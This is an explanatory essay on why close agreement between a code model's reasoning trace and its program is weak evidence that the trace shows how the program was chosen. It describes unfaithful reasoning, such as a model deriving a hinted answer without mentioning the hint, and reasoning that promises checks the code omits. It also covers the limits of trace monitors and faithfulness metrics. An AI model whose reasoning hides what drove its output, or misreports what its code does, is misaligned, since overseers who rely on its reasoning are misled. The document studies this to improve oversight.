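# Why high agreement between a code model's reasoning and its code is weak evidence of transparency

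## What it means for reasoning and code to agree

A code model is a language model for writing or repairing programs. Many code models answer a request in two parts. The first, which researchers call a reasoning trace or chain of thought, restates the problem and describes a plan for solving it in ordinary language. The second is the program. The two parts often agree, meaning that the program uses the method described in the trace.

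A trace is transparent to the degree that a reader can learn from it what determined the program. If the trace describes sorting a list and the program sorts a list, a reader may naturally conclude that the trace shows why the program sorts, but this is true only if the trace is transparent. Agreement between trace and program is much easier to check than transparency because it requires only the two texts, so people tend to use it as a substitute.

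### From prompt to program

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, which contains the request and any accompanying instructions or existing code, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Hundreds or thousands of repetitions produce the reasoning trace, and further repetitions produce the program. The same network generates both, whether the system returns the trace in a separate field or returns everything as one continuous text.

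Niousha, Kang and Norouzi (2026), in *INSIDE the Student's Mind*, train models to imitate students on a programming course, and they write the two stages compactly. With x for the prompt, z for the trace and c for the code,

$$z \sim M(\cdot \mid x), \qquad c \sim M(\cdot \mid z, x).$$

In words, the model M samples a trace given the prompt, then samples code given both the prompt and the trace. The notation doesn't specify how much the code depends on each. The choice of algorithm might come from the trace, or it might come directly from the prompt, in which case a different trace would have led to the same code.

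The trace appears to show this process largely because it comes before the program, where a human programmer's planning would come. It is also often worded like a programmer's plan ("I will sort the list first"). *Playing Psychic* (2026), a study of reasoning traces on coding tasks, describes models as producing traces "before committing to a solution". This is a fair description of the order of the text, but the text alone does not show when the model commits to a solution.

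The trace is also the only part of the computation that a person can read without special tools, since the network's activations behind each token are a large array of numbers. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, point out that this difference can make the trace appear to be a complete account of the computation. On their view, the trace is a learned representation like the others inside the network, and its contents depend on the pressures that shaped it in training. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026), which studies code generation and bug fixing, similarly treats the trace as "an additional generated artifact" alongside the program.

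This matters in practice because a developer reads the reasoning first, and it shapes how far the developer trusts the code, as Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026) note in *Décalage*, a study of small code models. They write that the reasoning in their own data is "not a record of how the code was produced".

### A worked example

Suppose the task is to return the two closest numbers in a list. The model writes this trace:

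> The two closest numbers must be neighbours once the list is in order. Sort, then compare neighbours, keep the pair with the smallest gap, and return it.

Then it writes this program:

```python
def closest_two(numbers):
    ordered = sorted(numbers)
    best = (ordered[0], ordered[1])
    for a, b in zip(ordered, ordered[1:]):
        if b - a < best[1] - best[0]:
            best = (a, b)
    return best
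```

For the list [1, 9, 13, 23] the gaps between neighbours are 8, 4 and 10, and the program returns 9 and 13.

To score the agreement by hand, split the trace into separate claims about the program and look for each one in the code:

1. The program sorts the list. The first line of the body does this.
2. It compares neighbours. The loop pairs each number with the next one in order.
3. It keeps the pair with the smallest gap. The `if` statement does this.
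4. It returns that pair. The last line does.

The program matches all four claims in the trace. The agreement score is the share of a trace's claims that the program matches, so here it is 1.

The scorer has to make choices even in a case this small. The trace's opening sentence, that the closest numbers must be neighbours in the sorted list, is true and explains why the method works. But it is a claim about numbers, and no line of the program confirms it. A strict scorer who counted it as a fifth, unsupported claim would give the same trace and program 4/5, or 0.8.

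The score also doesn't account for code behavior that the trace omits. If two pairs tie for the smallest gap, this program keeps the first, because the comparison uses "less than" rather than "less than or equal". The trace doesn't mention ties, but the omission doesn't lower the score because the score counts only claims that the trace makes.

Stated reasons are a bigger problem than omissions. Suppose the trace also contained the sentence "sorting is better than checking every pair, because it is faster". That is true for long lists, and the program is consistent with it, but the program would look the same if speed had played no part in the choice. The code can confirm that the program sorts, but not why the model chose sorting, which is what a reader looking for transparency wants to know.

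### Correct, plausible, matching, faithful

Four properties of a trace and its program are easy to confuse. The program is correct if it does what the task requires, which tests can check. The trace is plausible if a competent reader finds it a sensible way to approach the problem. The trace may also agree with the program, as described above. Finally, the trace is faithful if it describes the process that actually produced the program. A reader can judge correctness, plausibility and agreement from the task, the trace and the program, but faithfulness depends on the process itself, which none of them contains.

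Small changes to the example show that agreement between trace and program is separate from correctness and from passing a test. Suppose the trace reads "compare each number with the next one in the list", with no mention of sorting, and the program does just that. The two agree perfectly, and the program returns 9 and 13 for [1, 9, 13, 23] because that list is already in order. For [9, 1, 13, 23], however, it returns 9 and 1, which is wrong. If the trace instead stays as it was in the original example and only the program loses its sorting step, the program still passes the test on [1, 9, 13, 23] but no longer matches the trace.

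*ReCode* (2025), a method for training code models with rewards for their reasoning, uses a language model as a judge to grade the output. Its instructions tell the judge to consider both whether the reasoning is sound and whether the code implements it. The judge may answer "Yes" only if the reasoning is flawed and the code consistently follows it. A score that measured only agreement would rate this case as highly as sound reasoning with matching code.

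In practice, too, the quality of a trace does not always match the correctness of its code. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are They All Good?*, collected 1,023 pairs of trace and code from three reasoning models on two benchmarks of real software tasks, and had people judge the traces. Of the 210 programs that passed their tests, 11.9% came with a flawed trace. The paper also reports that 18.5% of correct traces led to failing code, although the counts in its table, 56 out of 241, come to 23%. The annotators who examined failing cases could see the reference solution and the error messages, so their judgments of the traces were not independent of the code's results.

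Zhang and colleagues think the flawed traces still led to working code because the models corrected the mistakes using their own knowledge and their understanding of the context. If so, part of what determined those programs was not in the traces.

### Ways of measuring agreement

Hand scoring does not scale, so researchers usually give the job to a judge model. Niousha and colleagues have theirs split a trace into a set of claims V = {v₁, …, vₙ} and decide for each claim whether the code reflects it. The score is the fraction that it does:

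$$\text{Alignment} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i=1}^{|V|} \mathbb{1}(v_i),$$

where the indicator is 1 for a claim that the code reflects and 0 for any other. They built the measure for a slightly different purpose. Their traces are imagined inner monologues of students, and the judge compares the claims with the edit that the real student made. Put the model's own program in place of the student's edit, and the formula gives the agreement score of the worked example.

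Niousha and colleagues annotated 25 of the monologues by hand, and their labels matched the judge's 88.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.754 (kappa discounts matches expected by chance). That is respectable, but it leaves about one label in eight in dispute, so a difference of a few points between two agreement scores probably means little. The formula also gives every claim the same weight. "Return the pair" counts as much as "sort the list", so a trace full of safe, obvious claims will score well.

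Mahmud and colleagues replaced the judge with a mechanical test. They had four open code models, of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, write C++ functions from 166 sections of public requirements documents. When the reasoning for a function mentioned a check, such as validating an input, they searched the function for any of a list of code patterns that count as a check. The search found no check in 50.1% of these functions when the prompt asked for secure code, and in 66.5% when the prompt was general. One function was meant to validate a website's HTML. Its reasoning covered parsing, validation and a scan for harmful content, and named suitable libraries, but the function contained only comments and the line `return true`.

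So agreement is not automatic, at least in small models, and testing for it can catch mismatches that a trusting reader would miss. The test is crude, though, because it detects only whether a function has some recognised check, which may not be the one in the reasoning, and it misses checks written in an unfamiliar form. Mahmud and colleagues compared several of their other measures with human labels but not this one, so the 50.1% is better read as a sign of a large gap than as an exact rate.

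A third approach gives a second model the trace without the program and asks it to write the program again. If the result behaves like the original, the trace apparently contained enough information to reproduce that behavior. The closest precedents use descriptions of existing code instead of reasoning traces. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) scores a description by the fraction of the original tests that the regenerated code passes. The method is good at exposing omissions, which the claim fraction ignores, such as a missing output string that the tests look for or a missing rule against modifying the input. However, the second model's mistakes can also lower a description's score. In the larger files of that benchmark, one syntax error or bad import in the regenerated code often stopped every test from running, which reduced the score to zero.

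The opposite error, in which a rebuild succeeds although the trace is incomplete, is more worrying for transparency. A capable second model can fill gaps from its own knowledge. Given only the words "find the two closest numbers in a list", it may well write a program that sorts the list and compares neighbours, although the description contains no method. *Credo* (2026), which rebuilds the programs that direct language models through multi-step tasks, acknowledges that matching accuracy alone would not distinguish a faithful reconstruction from an entirely different program, so it also compares running costs. *Round-Trip Mutation Testing* (2026) translates programs into descriptions and back specifically to obtain variants that differ from the original. A successful rebuild is therefore evidence of sufficiency, meaning that the trace contains enough to determine the program, but the second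 model's own knowledge makes even that evidence uncertain.

All of these methods compare finished texts, and none of them examines the first model as it works. Anwar and colleagues use a judge to assess whether the output agrees with the trace. They test separately whether the trace influences the output, by cutting the trace short and measuring how the probabilities of the outcomes change.

### Six models on BigCodeBench

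Human annotators can in principle notice things that a judge model or a pattern search would miss. In *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025) used human annotators to examine reasoning on 100 tasks from BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 Python tasks that draw on 139 libraries. They sampled 14 tasks from its hard set and 86 from the rest, and ran six reasoning models on each: DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen's QwQ. These models date from 2024 and 2025 and are several generations behind the current ones. The 600 traces contained 3,772 steps.

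Twenty-one graduate students in computing graded the traces, with three assigned to each task. They judged whether each step was essential and whether it followed from the steps before it, and they listed which of the task's requirements each trace addressed. Their grades were consistent (intraclass correlations between 0.86 and 0.93, where 1 is perfect). Xue and colleagues then sorted the faults into a taxonomy that includes claim-implementation mismatch, in which the model claims one approach in its reasoning and then implements something different or contradictory.

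Mismatch is one of five patterns in a family of logic faults. The whole family appeared in 7.5% of the 600 cases, so mismatch alone appeared in at most 7.5%. By contrast, 44.5% of the cases had gaps in coverage, mostly edge cases missing from the trace.

The 7.5% comes from the reasoning traces alone, so it is not an upper limit on how often reasoning and code disagree. The definition places the contradictory implementation in "later steps" of the trace, and the annotators' files contained the task and the six traces but did not mention the final programs. The paper's illustration fits this reading. The task was to draw a chart of two data series and mark their shared values with dashed lines. The trace specified vertical lines, but the values ran up the vertical axis, so the lines should have been horizontal. The trace would therefore conflict with the task even if the program drew vertical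 lines exactly as planned.

More than nine in ten traces in the study had no logic fault, yet fewer than four in ten programs passed their tests, so a coherent trace is little guarantee of working code. The study also provides limited evidence about ordinary traces, because the students read reasoning written for readers and to a template. Xue and colleagues prompted every model to set out its reasoning in numbered steps because raw traces are long and hard to grade. They did this even for DeepSeek-R1, which supplies a raw trace.

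For the list [1, 9, 13, 23], the trace about sorting and comparing neighbours gets a score of 1 from a judge. An annotator would find no mismatch to mark, and a second model could easily rebuild the program from the trace. The model may have worked out the method in the trace and then followed it. But it could also have written the trace to explain code it already had, or the choice of program could have been fixed before the trace was finished. Both texts could have come from a familiar pattern in the training data, or training could have rewarded the model for making them match. Any of these processes can produce exactly this trace and program, so a reader cannot tell from the match alone which one took place.

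## How much a high agreement score should change one's mind

A match between reasoning and code can be evidence of how the model chose the program without proving it. The strength of that evidence depends on how often faithful traces match their programs compared with how often unfaithful ones do. If both match nearly every time, a match should barely change a reader's mind.

### Four causal structures behind a match

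When two things occur together more often than chance would produce, it seems that either one causes the other or something else causes both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* credits Hans Reichenbach with the first precise version of this idea. Reasoning traces and programs occur together in this way, and at least four causal structures could explain it.

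Readers usually assume that the prompt leads to the trace and the trace leads to the code. In the example of the two closest numbers, that would mean the model works out in the trace that it only needs to compare neighbours, and writes a sort because of that plan. A different plan in the trace would have led to a different program.

The prompt may also lead directly to the choice of program, with the trace only describing that choice. This could happen if the network selected a program before writing the plan or if the prompt already contained the finished code.

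A single cue can also produce both the reasoning and the code. The phrase "two closest numbers in a list" may have often appeared in the training data near explanations of sorting and programs that sort. The phrase would then lead the model to produce the familiar explanation and program, which match because they matched in the training data.

Finally, developers may have rewarded the model during training when its reasoning and code agreed. This explanation concerns how the model was trained rather than how it gets from a prompt to a program, so it can be true alongside any of the others. Such training could make the model follow its plans more closely, but it could equally teach the model to better describe programs it would have written anyway.

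Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, drew causal diagrams of this kind for maths and logic problems. In their common-cause diagram, the prompt produces both the reasoning and the answer, and neither affects the other. They point out that this structure is hard to recognise from the response unless the reasoning and the answer visibly conflict.

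Researchers can tell the structures apart by experiment, but not by reading. In the follow-up *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) put random content into parts of a model's written reasoning and measured how often the answer was still correct. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 81.6% of the time with its own reasoning but only 4.0% of the time with the altered reasoning. On nine-digit addition, the same change barely affected accuracy (99.8% against 99.4%). Suggesting a wrong answer in the prompt cut accuracy on addition to 82.6% but did not reduce it on multiplication. The model wrote out its working in both tasks, but its answers depended on that working only in multiplication.

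Fu and colleagues ran such tests on five ordinary models and five reasoning models, with six tasks for each. The results suggested a chain in 30% of model-task pairs for the ordinary models and 63% for the reasoning models. These shares are a poor guide to how often current code models follow their traces, because they come from significance tests on maths and logic problems, and because Fu and colleagues think real behaviour is probably a mixture of reasoning and explaining. But the results are a good reason not to assume a chain by default, especially since the same model can follow its reasoning on one task and bypass it on another.

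### One match and one mismatch

To see how far a match should move a reader, count a trace and its program as a match if the agreement score is above some high threshold, and as a mismatch otherwise. Bayes' rule then gives the reader's new odds:

$$\frac{P(F \mid m)}{P(U \mid m)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(U)} \times \frac{P(m \mid F)}{P(m \mid U)}.$$

Here F means that the trace is faithful, U that it is unfaithful, and m that it matches the program. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a match if the trace is faithful divided by the probability of a match if it is unfaithful.

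Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of faithful traces match their programs (the rest fail because the model slips while carrying out its plan) and that 87% of unfaithful traces match too. A match then multiplies the odds that a trace is faithful by 0.95/0.87, or about 1.09. A reader who thought the trace 50% likely to be faithful would move to 52% after seeing a match, and one who started at 80% would move to 81%.

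A mismatch has a likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.13, or about 0.38, and takes the reader from 50% down to about 28%. It would take eleven matches to make up for that. A mismatch has a larger effect than a match because the eight-point difference between the two rates is proportionally much larger between 5% and 13% than between 87% and 95%. The reader also had a 91% chance of seeing a match, which would add about 2 points, and only a 9% chance of seeing a mismatch, which would remove about 22. The expected gain and loss cancel out, as they must for anyone who reasons consistently.

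Agreement scores are more useful for raising suspicion than for removing it, but even the suspicion depends on an accurate judge. If the judge gets one pair in ten wrong, in either direction, a reported mismatch lowers the probability of transparency only to about 41%, instead of 28%, while a reported match still raises it to 52%. The judge's errors therefore mainly weaken the evidence from mismatches, which were the more informative cases.

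### A hundred matches

Weak evidence adds up over repeated samples. Suppose that either all of a model's traces are faithful or none are, and that 100 independent samples all match. Multiplying 100 likelihood ratios of about 1.09 gives roughly 6,600, which would raise a reader's confidence that the traces are faithful from 50% to above 99.9%. A faithful model would typically produce about 95 matches and 5 mismatches, and even that result would favour faithfulness by about 36 to 1.

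This arithmetic is correct, and if someone knew both rates, agreement scores would be a good test of a model. But the result depends heavily on the 87%. The table shows how the result changes when only that number varies. Each row assumes that faithful traces match 95% of the time and the reader starts at 50%.

| How often unfaithful traces match | Probability of faithfulness after one match | After one mismatch | Odds after 100 straight matches |
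|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 52.2% | 27.8% | 6,600 to 1 for |
| 94% | 50.3% | 45.5% | 2.9 to 1 for |
| 95% | 50.0% | 50.0% | even |
| 97% | 49.5% | 62.5% | 8 to 1 against |

If unfaithful traces match as often as faithful ones, a million matches are no more evidence of faithfulness than one. *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs* (2023), a study of how people combine evidence, makes the general point that evidence is uninformative if it would come out one-sided whatever the truth is. In the last row, a match even counts slightly against faithfulness. This could easily happen, because a model that describes a program it has already chosen only has to describe it accurately, whereas a model that follows a plan can make mistakes in carrying it out. Niousha and colleagues measured 95.2% agreement for reasoning that a model wrote with the finished code in view, well within the range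 of 86.9% to 99.0% for models that they prompted to reason first.

Researchers seldom know the match rate for unfaithful traces, because measuring it requires traces already known to be unfaithful. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) acknowledges that no gold-standard measure of faithfulness exists when the model's underlying reasoning is unknown. The nearest substitute is expert opinion. For *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), experts labelled more than 1,000 traces from four models, using eight written principles for recognising unfaithfulness. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) reanalysed 1,303 of these and counted 340 (26%) as unfaithful. None of the four question sets was about programming, so neither that share nor any match rate from the same data would safely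 apply to code.

Angdembay and colleagues did find that careful reading helps somewhat in detecting unfaithful traces. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to score each trace for unfaithfulness. Given one trace that the experts had called unfaithful and one that they had called faithful, it gave the unfaithful one the higher score 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among traces that led to wrong answers, this fell to 68%. But GPT-4o-mini was scoring unfaithfulness in general, which is a broader task than checking whether claims match an output, and its scores were measured against the experts' opinions. Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, avoided relying on opinion by designing tasks whose outputs reveal which intermediate steps the model must have computed. On the resulting 3,066 labelled traces, most existing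 measures of faithfulness did little better than guessing, and the best reached 70% on the same kind of comparison.

Another problem with multiplying ratios is that a hundred matches from one model may all have the same hidden cause. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, worked through a similar case with witnesses at a police line-up. They assumed that a witness picks out a guilty suspect about half the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They also allowed a 1% chance of a biased line-up, in which every witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. Starting from a 50% probability of guilt, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise it to 95%. After the first few, each additional witness who agrees makes a biased line-up more likely.

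The same thing can happen with traces. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a model's traces have a 50% chance of being faithful, in which case they match the code 95% of the time; a 40% chance of being careless, in which case they match 87% of the time; and a 10% chance of being fluent descriptions of programs already chosen, in which case they match 99% of the time. The first matches are mainly evidence against carelessness, so the probability of faithfulness rises, reaching 63% after 17 matches. It then falls, because an unbroken run is more likely with fluent descriptions than with a faithful model that sometimes slips. The probability is below 50% by the 39th straight match and about 7% by the 100th.

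### Specific claims

A match seems to deserve more weight when the reasoning is specific. "Process the list carefully and return the result" would match almost any program for the task, while a plan to sort the list and compare neighbours would match only some of them. If a model wrote detailed plans with no regard to the program, perhaps one in a hundred would match by luck. A match would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.01, or 95, against that possibility, which is strong evidence from a single sample.

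Agreement on specific details is good evidence against luck and generic filler, so a scorer should give vague claims little credit. But it is no evidence against the possibility that the trace describes a program the model had already chosen. Such a trace could add that the program keeps the first pair in a tie. That detail would make a lucky match much less likely, but anyone looking at the code could easily supply it.

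Philosophers of science have long argued about a similar difference, between a theory that predicts a result and one built to fit a known result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites the results and guesses that the next flip will be heads. Another person announces all 100 results before the first flip, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Both have now given the same list, and it is a specific one, since 99 flips can come out in 2⁹⁹ ways. Yet only the person who announced the results in advance has given a reason to believe the guess about the hundredth flip.

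A trace is a prediction of the program only if the model had not yet chosen the program when it wrote the trace. It looks like a prediction either way, because it comes before the program on the page.

Colin Howson argued that data can strongly support a hypothesis even when the hypothesis was built from them. In his example, someone draws many tickets from an urn of black and white ones, sees what fraction are black, and proposes that the urn holds about the same fraction. He was replying to the philosopher Ronald Giere, who held that facts used to build a hypothesis can't support it because they had no chance of refuting it. Howson's point seems right, but it applies only to what a trace claims about the program. A trace written from the code can describe the program very well, and a high agreement score confirms that it does. Whether the plan guided the model is a separate hypothesis about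 where the trace came from, and the quality of the description is not evidence for or against it.

*Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004) suggests that fitting known data is a defective method only when nothing guards against overfitting, or fitting accidents of the data that won't recur. Similarly, an overfitted trace would fit this one program but wouldn't help predict what the model would write if the request changed slightly. An agreement score can't detect this because it is based only on the one program.

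### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

The discussion so far has treated faithfulness as a single property that a trace has or lacks. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) divides it into three properties and measures them in code repair and other tasks. In the paper's notation, P is the prompt, C is the trace and A is the answer, which for a code model is the program.

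A trace is sufficient if someone who has read it has little uncertainty left about the program. This remaining uncertainty is the entropy H(A | C), measured in bits, where A is the program and C is the trace. It is one bit if the trace leaves two equally likely programs and zero if it leaves only one.

A trace is complete if I(P; A | C) is close to zero. This quantity, the conditional mutual information, is the amount that the prompt still reveals about the program after someone has read the trace:

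$$I(P; A \mid C) = H(A \mid C) - H(A \mid P, C).$$

Jia and colleagues give the example of a misleading hint in the prompt that changes the answer but barely changes the trace. A reader would foresee the new answer from the trace and the hint together, but not from the trace alone, so the trace is incomplete.

A trace is necessary if the program depends causally on it, so that changing the trace would change the program.

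These properties are different from the usefulness of a trace, though easy to confuse with it. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a very similar formula to measure how much the reasoning reveals about the correct code beyond what the problem description does. In its experiments, GPT-5-Mini wrote structured plans for other models to turn into code, and the plans improved the rate of passing all tests at the first attempt by 5% to 12% on average. The plans were useful, but they couldn't have been a record of how the coding model thought, because another model had written them.

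Jia and colleagues call their three properties logically independent. Small variations on the running example show most of what they mean:

- A model chooses to sort as soon as it has read the prompt, then writes an exact description of the program it will produce. The trace is sufficient and complete, but it isn't necessary, because the model would have sorted whatever the trace contained.
- A model always writes "I will solve this carefully" and then picks one of two methods at random, whatever the prompt. The trace is complete, since the prompt adds nothing to it, but only because neither text helps to predict the program. One bit of uncertainty remains, so the trace isn't sufficient.
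- A model sorts because its trace calls for sorting, but it takes the rule for ties from a comment in the prompt that the trace leaves out. The trace is necessary, yet it is neither sufficient nor complete.

The independence has one exception. Because entropy is never negative, I(P; A | C) can't exceed H(A | C), which is zero when the trace fully determines the program. Such a trace is therefore automatically complete in the formal sense. Angdembay and colleagues show why this is a weak guarantee. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered E to a multiple-choice maths question. When the prompt included a hint towards B, the model wrote a coherent derivation of B that never mentioned the hint, and they judge that nothing on the surface distinguishes the result from genuine reasoning. If a model always derives whatever answer it gives, anyone who has read the trace knows the answer, and the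 hint adds no information about it. The formula therefore counts such traces as complete even though they omit what changed the answer.

Readers can't determine from a transcript whether the reasoning was necessary for the code, as Jia and colleagues note, because necessity concerns what would have happened with a different trace. For example, two models could both write plans to sort when the prompt mentions long lists and to check every pair when it mentions short ones. Model A follows its plan, while model B chooses the method again from the prompt without using the plan. Their transcripts are identical for every prompt, so the likelihood ratio between them is exactly 1 however many transcripts a reader collects. But if someone edits the plan for a long list to replace sorting with checking every pair, model A checks every pair and model B still sorts.

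Running the same prompt many times can give a reader slightly better evidence. The randomness in a response comes from the tokens the software picks, so if the traces describe sorting in some runs and checking every pair in others, and the programs match, then something in the text of the traces is influencing the programs. That influence might come only from the first few words, with the rest of the trace describing a choice they had already determined. And if every trace describes sorting, the reader has no variation to learn from.

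## Reasoning written from code that already exists

Readers can't tell from an ordinary transcript whether the model had already chosen its program when it wrote the reasoning. The order is certain when researchers have given a model a finished program and asked for the reasoning that might have led to it. That reasoning cannot have guided the program, so its agreement scores show how closely post-hoc reasoning can match code.

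### Thoughts written from students' edits

Niousha and colleagues wanted a student simulator that writes out its reasoning before it edits the code. Their data come from an introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley, where students submit an attempt, see which tests fail, often get a hint from an AI tutor, and try again. The records contain every attempt but none of the students' thoughts, so the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5 reconstruct the thoughts.

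For each edit, GPT-5 received the earlier attempts, the tutor's feedback and the submission that the student made next. It first described the student from the outside, with one sentence each on understanding, mood and next step. Then it wrote a short inner monologue in the student's voice, which the instructions wanted to be "informal, tentative, and sometimes incomplete". With x for the context, z for the thoughts and c for the student's next submission, the procedure is

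$$z \sim T(\cdot \mid x, c),$$

where T is the teacher model, here GPT-5. The code c is an input to the reasoning, whereas in ordinary generation the model samples c only after z.

The 95.2% agreement mentioned earlier is the average score that the judge, GPT-5-mini, gave to the monologues for 209 of these edits. Niousha and colleagues used this score, along with their hand labels, to check the judge, since thoughts written from an edit should match it. But this makes the study's standard example of near-perfect agreement reasoning that a model wrote from a finished edit.

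The researchers also ran GPT-5 in the usual order. It played the student, writing the thoughts and then the next submission, without seeing what the real student had done. The judge then compared the thoughts with the real student's edit and with GPT-5's own edit.

| When GPT-5 wrote the thoughts | Code that the judge compared them with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the student's edit | The student's edit | 95.2% |
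| Before writing its own edit | The student's edit | 45.5% and 53.5% |
| Before writing its own edit | Its own edit | 97.6% and 99.0% |

The paired figures are for two sets of problems. The rows aren't a controlled experiment, because the prompts differed and the first row covers students from a different semester. Still, the differences are large. GPT-5's thoughts matched code it had seen and code it was about to write, but only about half of its claims matched code it could neither see nor control. A high score therefore suggests some connection between the reasoning and the code, but doesn't show which came first.

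Niousha and colleagues also prompted five of Alibaba's open Qwen models to reason and then code. No model's reasoning agreed with its own code more than 93.2% of the time, which is lower than the score for reasoning written from existing code. Any agreement threshold low enough to accept these models' reasoning would therefore also accept reasoning written after the code. No model's reasoning matched the real students' edits more than 57.9% of the time, even after training for that purpose.

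Part of that shortfall arises because students are hard to predict. Niousha and colleagues examined 25 of the worst-scoring monologues from their trained simulators, and in 12 of them the student had resubmitted the same code. In one case, the tutor had explained how to use recursion to count the eights in a number. The simulator produced a sensible plan to check the last digit and then repeat on the rest, but the student handed in the same empty function again, which a writer who could see the next submission would have known.

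Some of the simulators' matches were real predictions. One student was writing a function that applies another function several times, and the tutor said to apply it to an argument. A trained simulator, without seeing the next attempt, wrote that the student might try `f = f(f(x))` inside the loop. The student made that odd change, and the monologue scored 100%. This is some evidence that the simulator had modeled how the student misread the hint. If GPT-5 had written the same words after seeing the edit, they would also have scored 100%, but the score would only have been evidence that GPT-5 can read an edit.

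The study is limited as evidence about code models in one important way: GPT-5 explained students' edits rather than its own, so its monologues were never a report on its own decisions. The monologues may be right about some students, but nobody recorded what the students were thinking. Niousha and colleagues call them a best-effort estimate, warn that they may be more orderly than real novices' thoughts, and suggest checking them by having students think aloud. The results show that an agreement score can't distinguish reasoning written after the code from reasoning written before it, but not that the traces models write before their own code are false.

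### Turning finished programs into reasoning

GPT-5's monologues were training data for the simulators. Other researchers generate reasoning from finished code on a larger scale, to train models that solve problems. Code suits this purpose because a computer can run it and record every intermediate value. Another model can then rewrite this record, called an execution trace, as prose.

The program for finding the two closest numbers shows how this works. Running it on the list [13, 1, 23, 9] produces a log like this:

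```
numbers = [13, 1, 23, 9]
ordered = [1, 9, 13, 23]
best = (1, 9)
a = 1,  b = 9
a = 9,  b = 13
best = (9, 13)
a = 13, b = 23
return (9, 13)
```

A model asked to turn the log into reasoning might write:

> First I put the numbers in order: 1, 9, 13, 23. I start with 1 and 9, which are 8 apart. Next, 9 and 13 are only 4 apart, so I keep them instead. The last two are 10 apart, so the answer is 9 and 13.

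The writer of the passage had the program, the intermediate values and the answer from the start. Every number is correct, and the passage still reads as if someone worked out the answer step by step.

Jung, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning*, generated reasoning from existing programs. They began with a public collection of Python programs on topics such as logic puzzles and scientific computation. The collection had no problem statements, so they used a version for which a language model had written a question to fit each program. They ran each program under a debugging tool that logs executed lines and changes to variables, and dropped runs that crashed, took over five seconds or produced more than 300 lines of log. Qwen3-32B then turned each log into a step-by-step solution. This gave them about 15,000 examples.

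The instructions tell Qwen3-32B to use the exact values from the log, to write no code, to "Pretend you are not given the execution trace", and not to mention following it in the solution. The pretence is needed because the trained model won't have a log and must learn from examples of working without one. The conversational form also improves the results. When Jung and colleagues trained a small model on the raw logs, its average score across their benchmarks fell from 56.7% to 36.4%, while training on the rewritten versions raised it to 58.5%.

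At IBM, Thakur, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Think Like You Execute*, generated the programs as well. Their pipeline works in three stages:

1. A language model writes a programming task, five candidate programs and 25 candidate tests.
2. The pipeline runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass and fail the same ones. It scores each group by multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests they all pass, then takes the shortest and most readable program from the best group.
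3. It runs that program and gives the code, log, input and output to the language model, which explains the run in "natural first-person" steps.

An automatic check then extracts variable names, values and words about control flow, such as loops and branches, from each sentence of the explanation and looks for them in the nearby part of the log. The check rejected about 30% of the samples, and 54,000 remained after this and other filtering. IBM used 25,000 of these in training its Granite models.

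Half of the method works backward from a given output to an input that would have produced it. Under the instructions, the writer must reason "like a detective" and not mention any input until the last step. But the writer has the log, which contains the input, and the final deduction must match it. The resulting argument is accurate, but it presents the input as a discovery when the writer never had to work it out.

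In both pipelines, the trained model is still given the program, because its task is to predict the program's output or input. *The Imitation Game* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) withholds the program from the trained model. Its method, MIMIC, starts from about 10,000 problems on Codeforces, a programming competition site, together with solutions that passed the site's tests. A language model reduces each problem to its mathematical core and rewrites it as an exam question with a realistic story. It also adds print statements to the solution so that running it shows the important intermediate values.

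After running the altered program and confirming its answer, the pipeline gives a model the question, the correct answer, the code and the recorded values, and has it write the reasoning. The instructions for this model ban programming terms, hedging and "references to the code or traces". The trained model receives only the question and the reasoning, with no sign that a program was involved.

One of their published examples shows that correct reasoning can still show signs of having been written from the answer. The task is to join the fragments zb, f, z, qk and q into the alphabetically first string. The log lists the fragments in their original order and then in the final order: f, qk, q, zb, z. The reasoning states a correct rule, to put fragment x before y if xy comes before yx. It then compares each fragment with the next one in the final order (f with qk, qk with q, q with zb, and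 zb with z) and gives the full order.

All four comparisons are right, and together they prove that the order is right. But five fragments make ten possible pairs, and these four are the pairs of neighbours in the finished order. Someone starting from the scrambled list would have to be lucky to choose only those four. The reasoning checks an order that the writer already had, though it reads as a search for one. The rule also came from the accepted program, and nothing in the reasoning shows how anyone would think of it.

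None of this would lower an agreement score, because the program does sort the fragments by that rule and the comparisons are consistent with it.

### What a model learns from such examples

In these texts, the solver picks a workable method immediately, makes few mistakes and never abandons an approach. That is easy for a writer who starts from a working program. A person solving the problem for the first time would probably try something else first or be unsure which method to use. A model trained on many such texts can learn to write in the first person about choosing and discovering a method, although the writers it imitates did neither.

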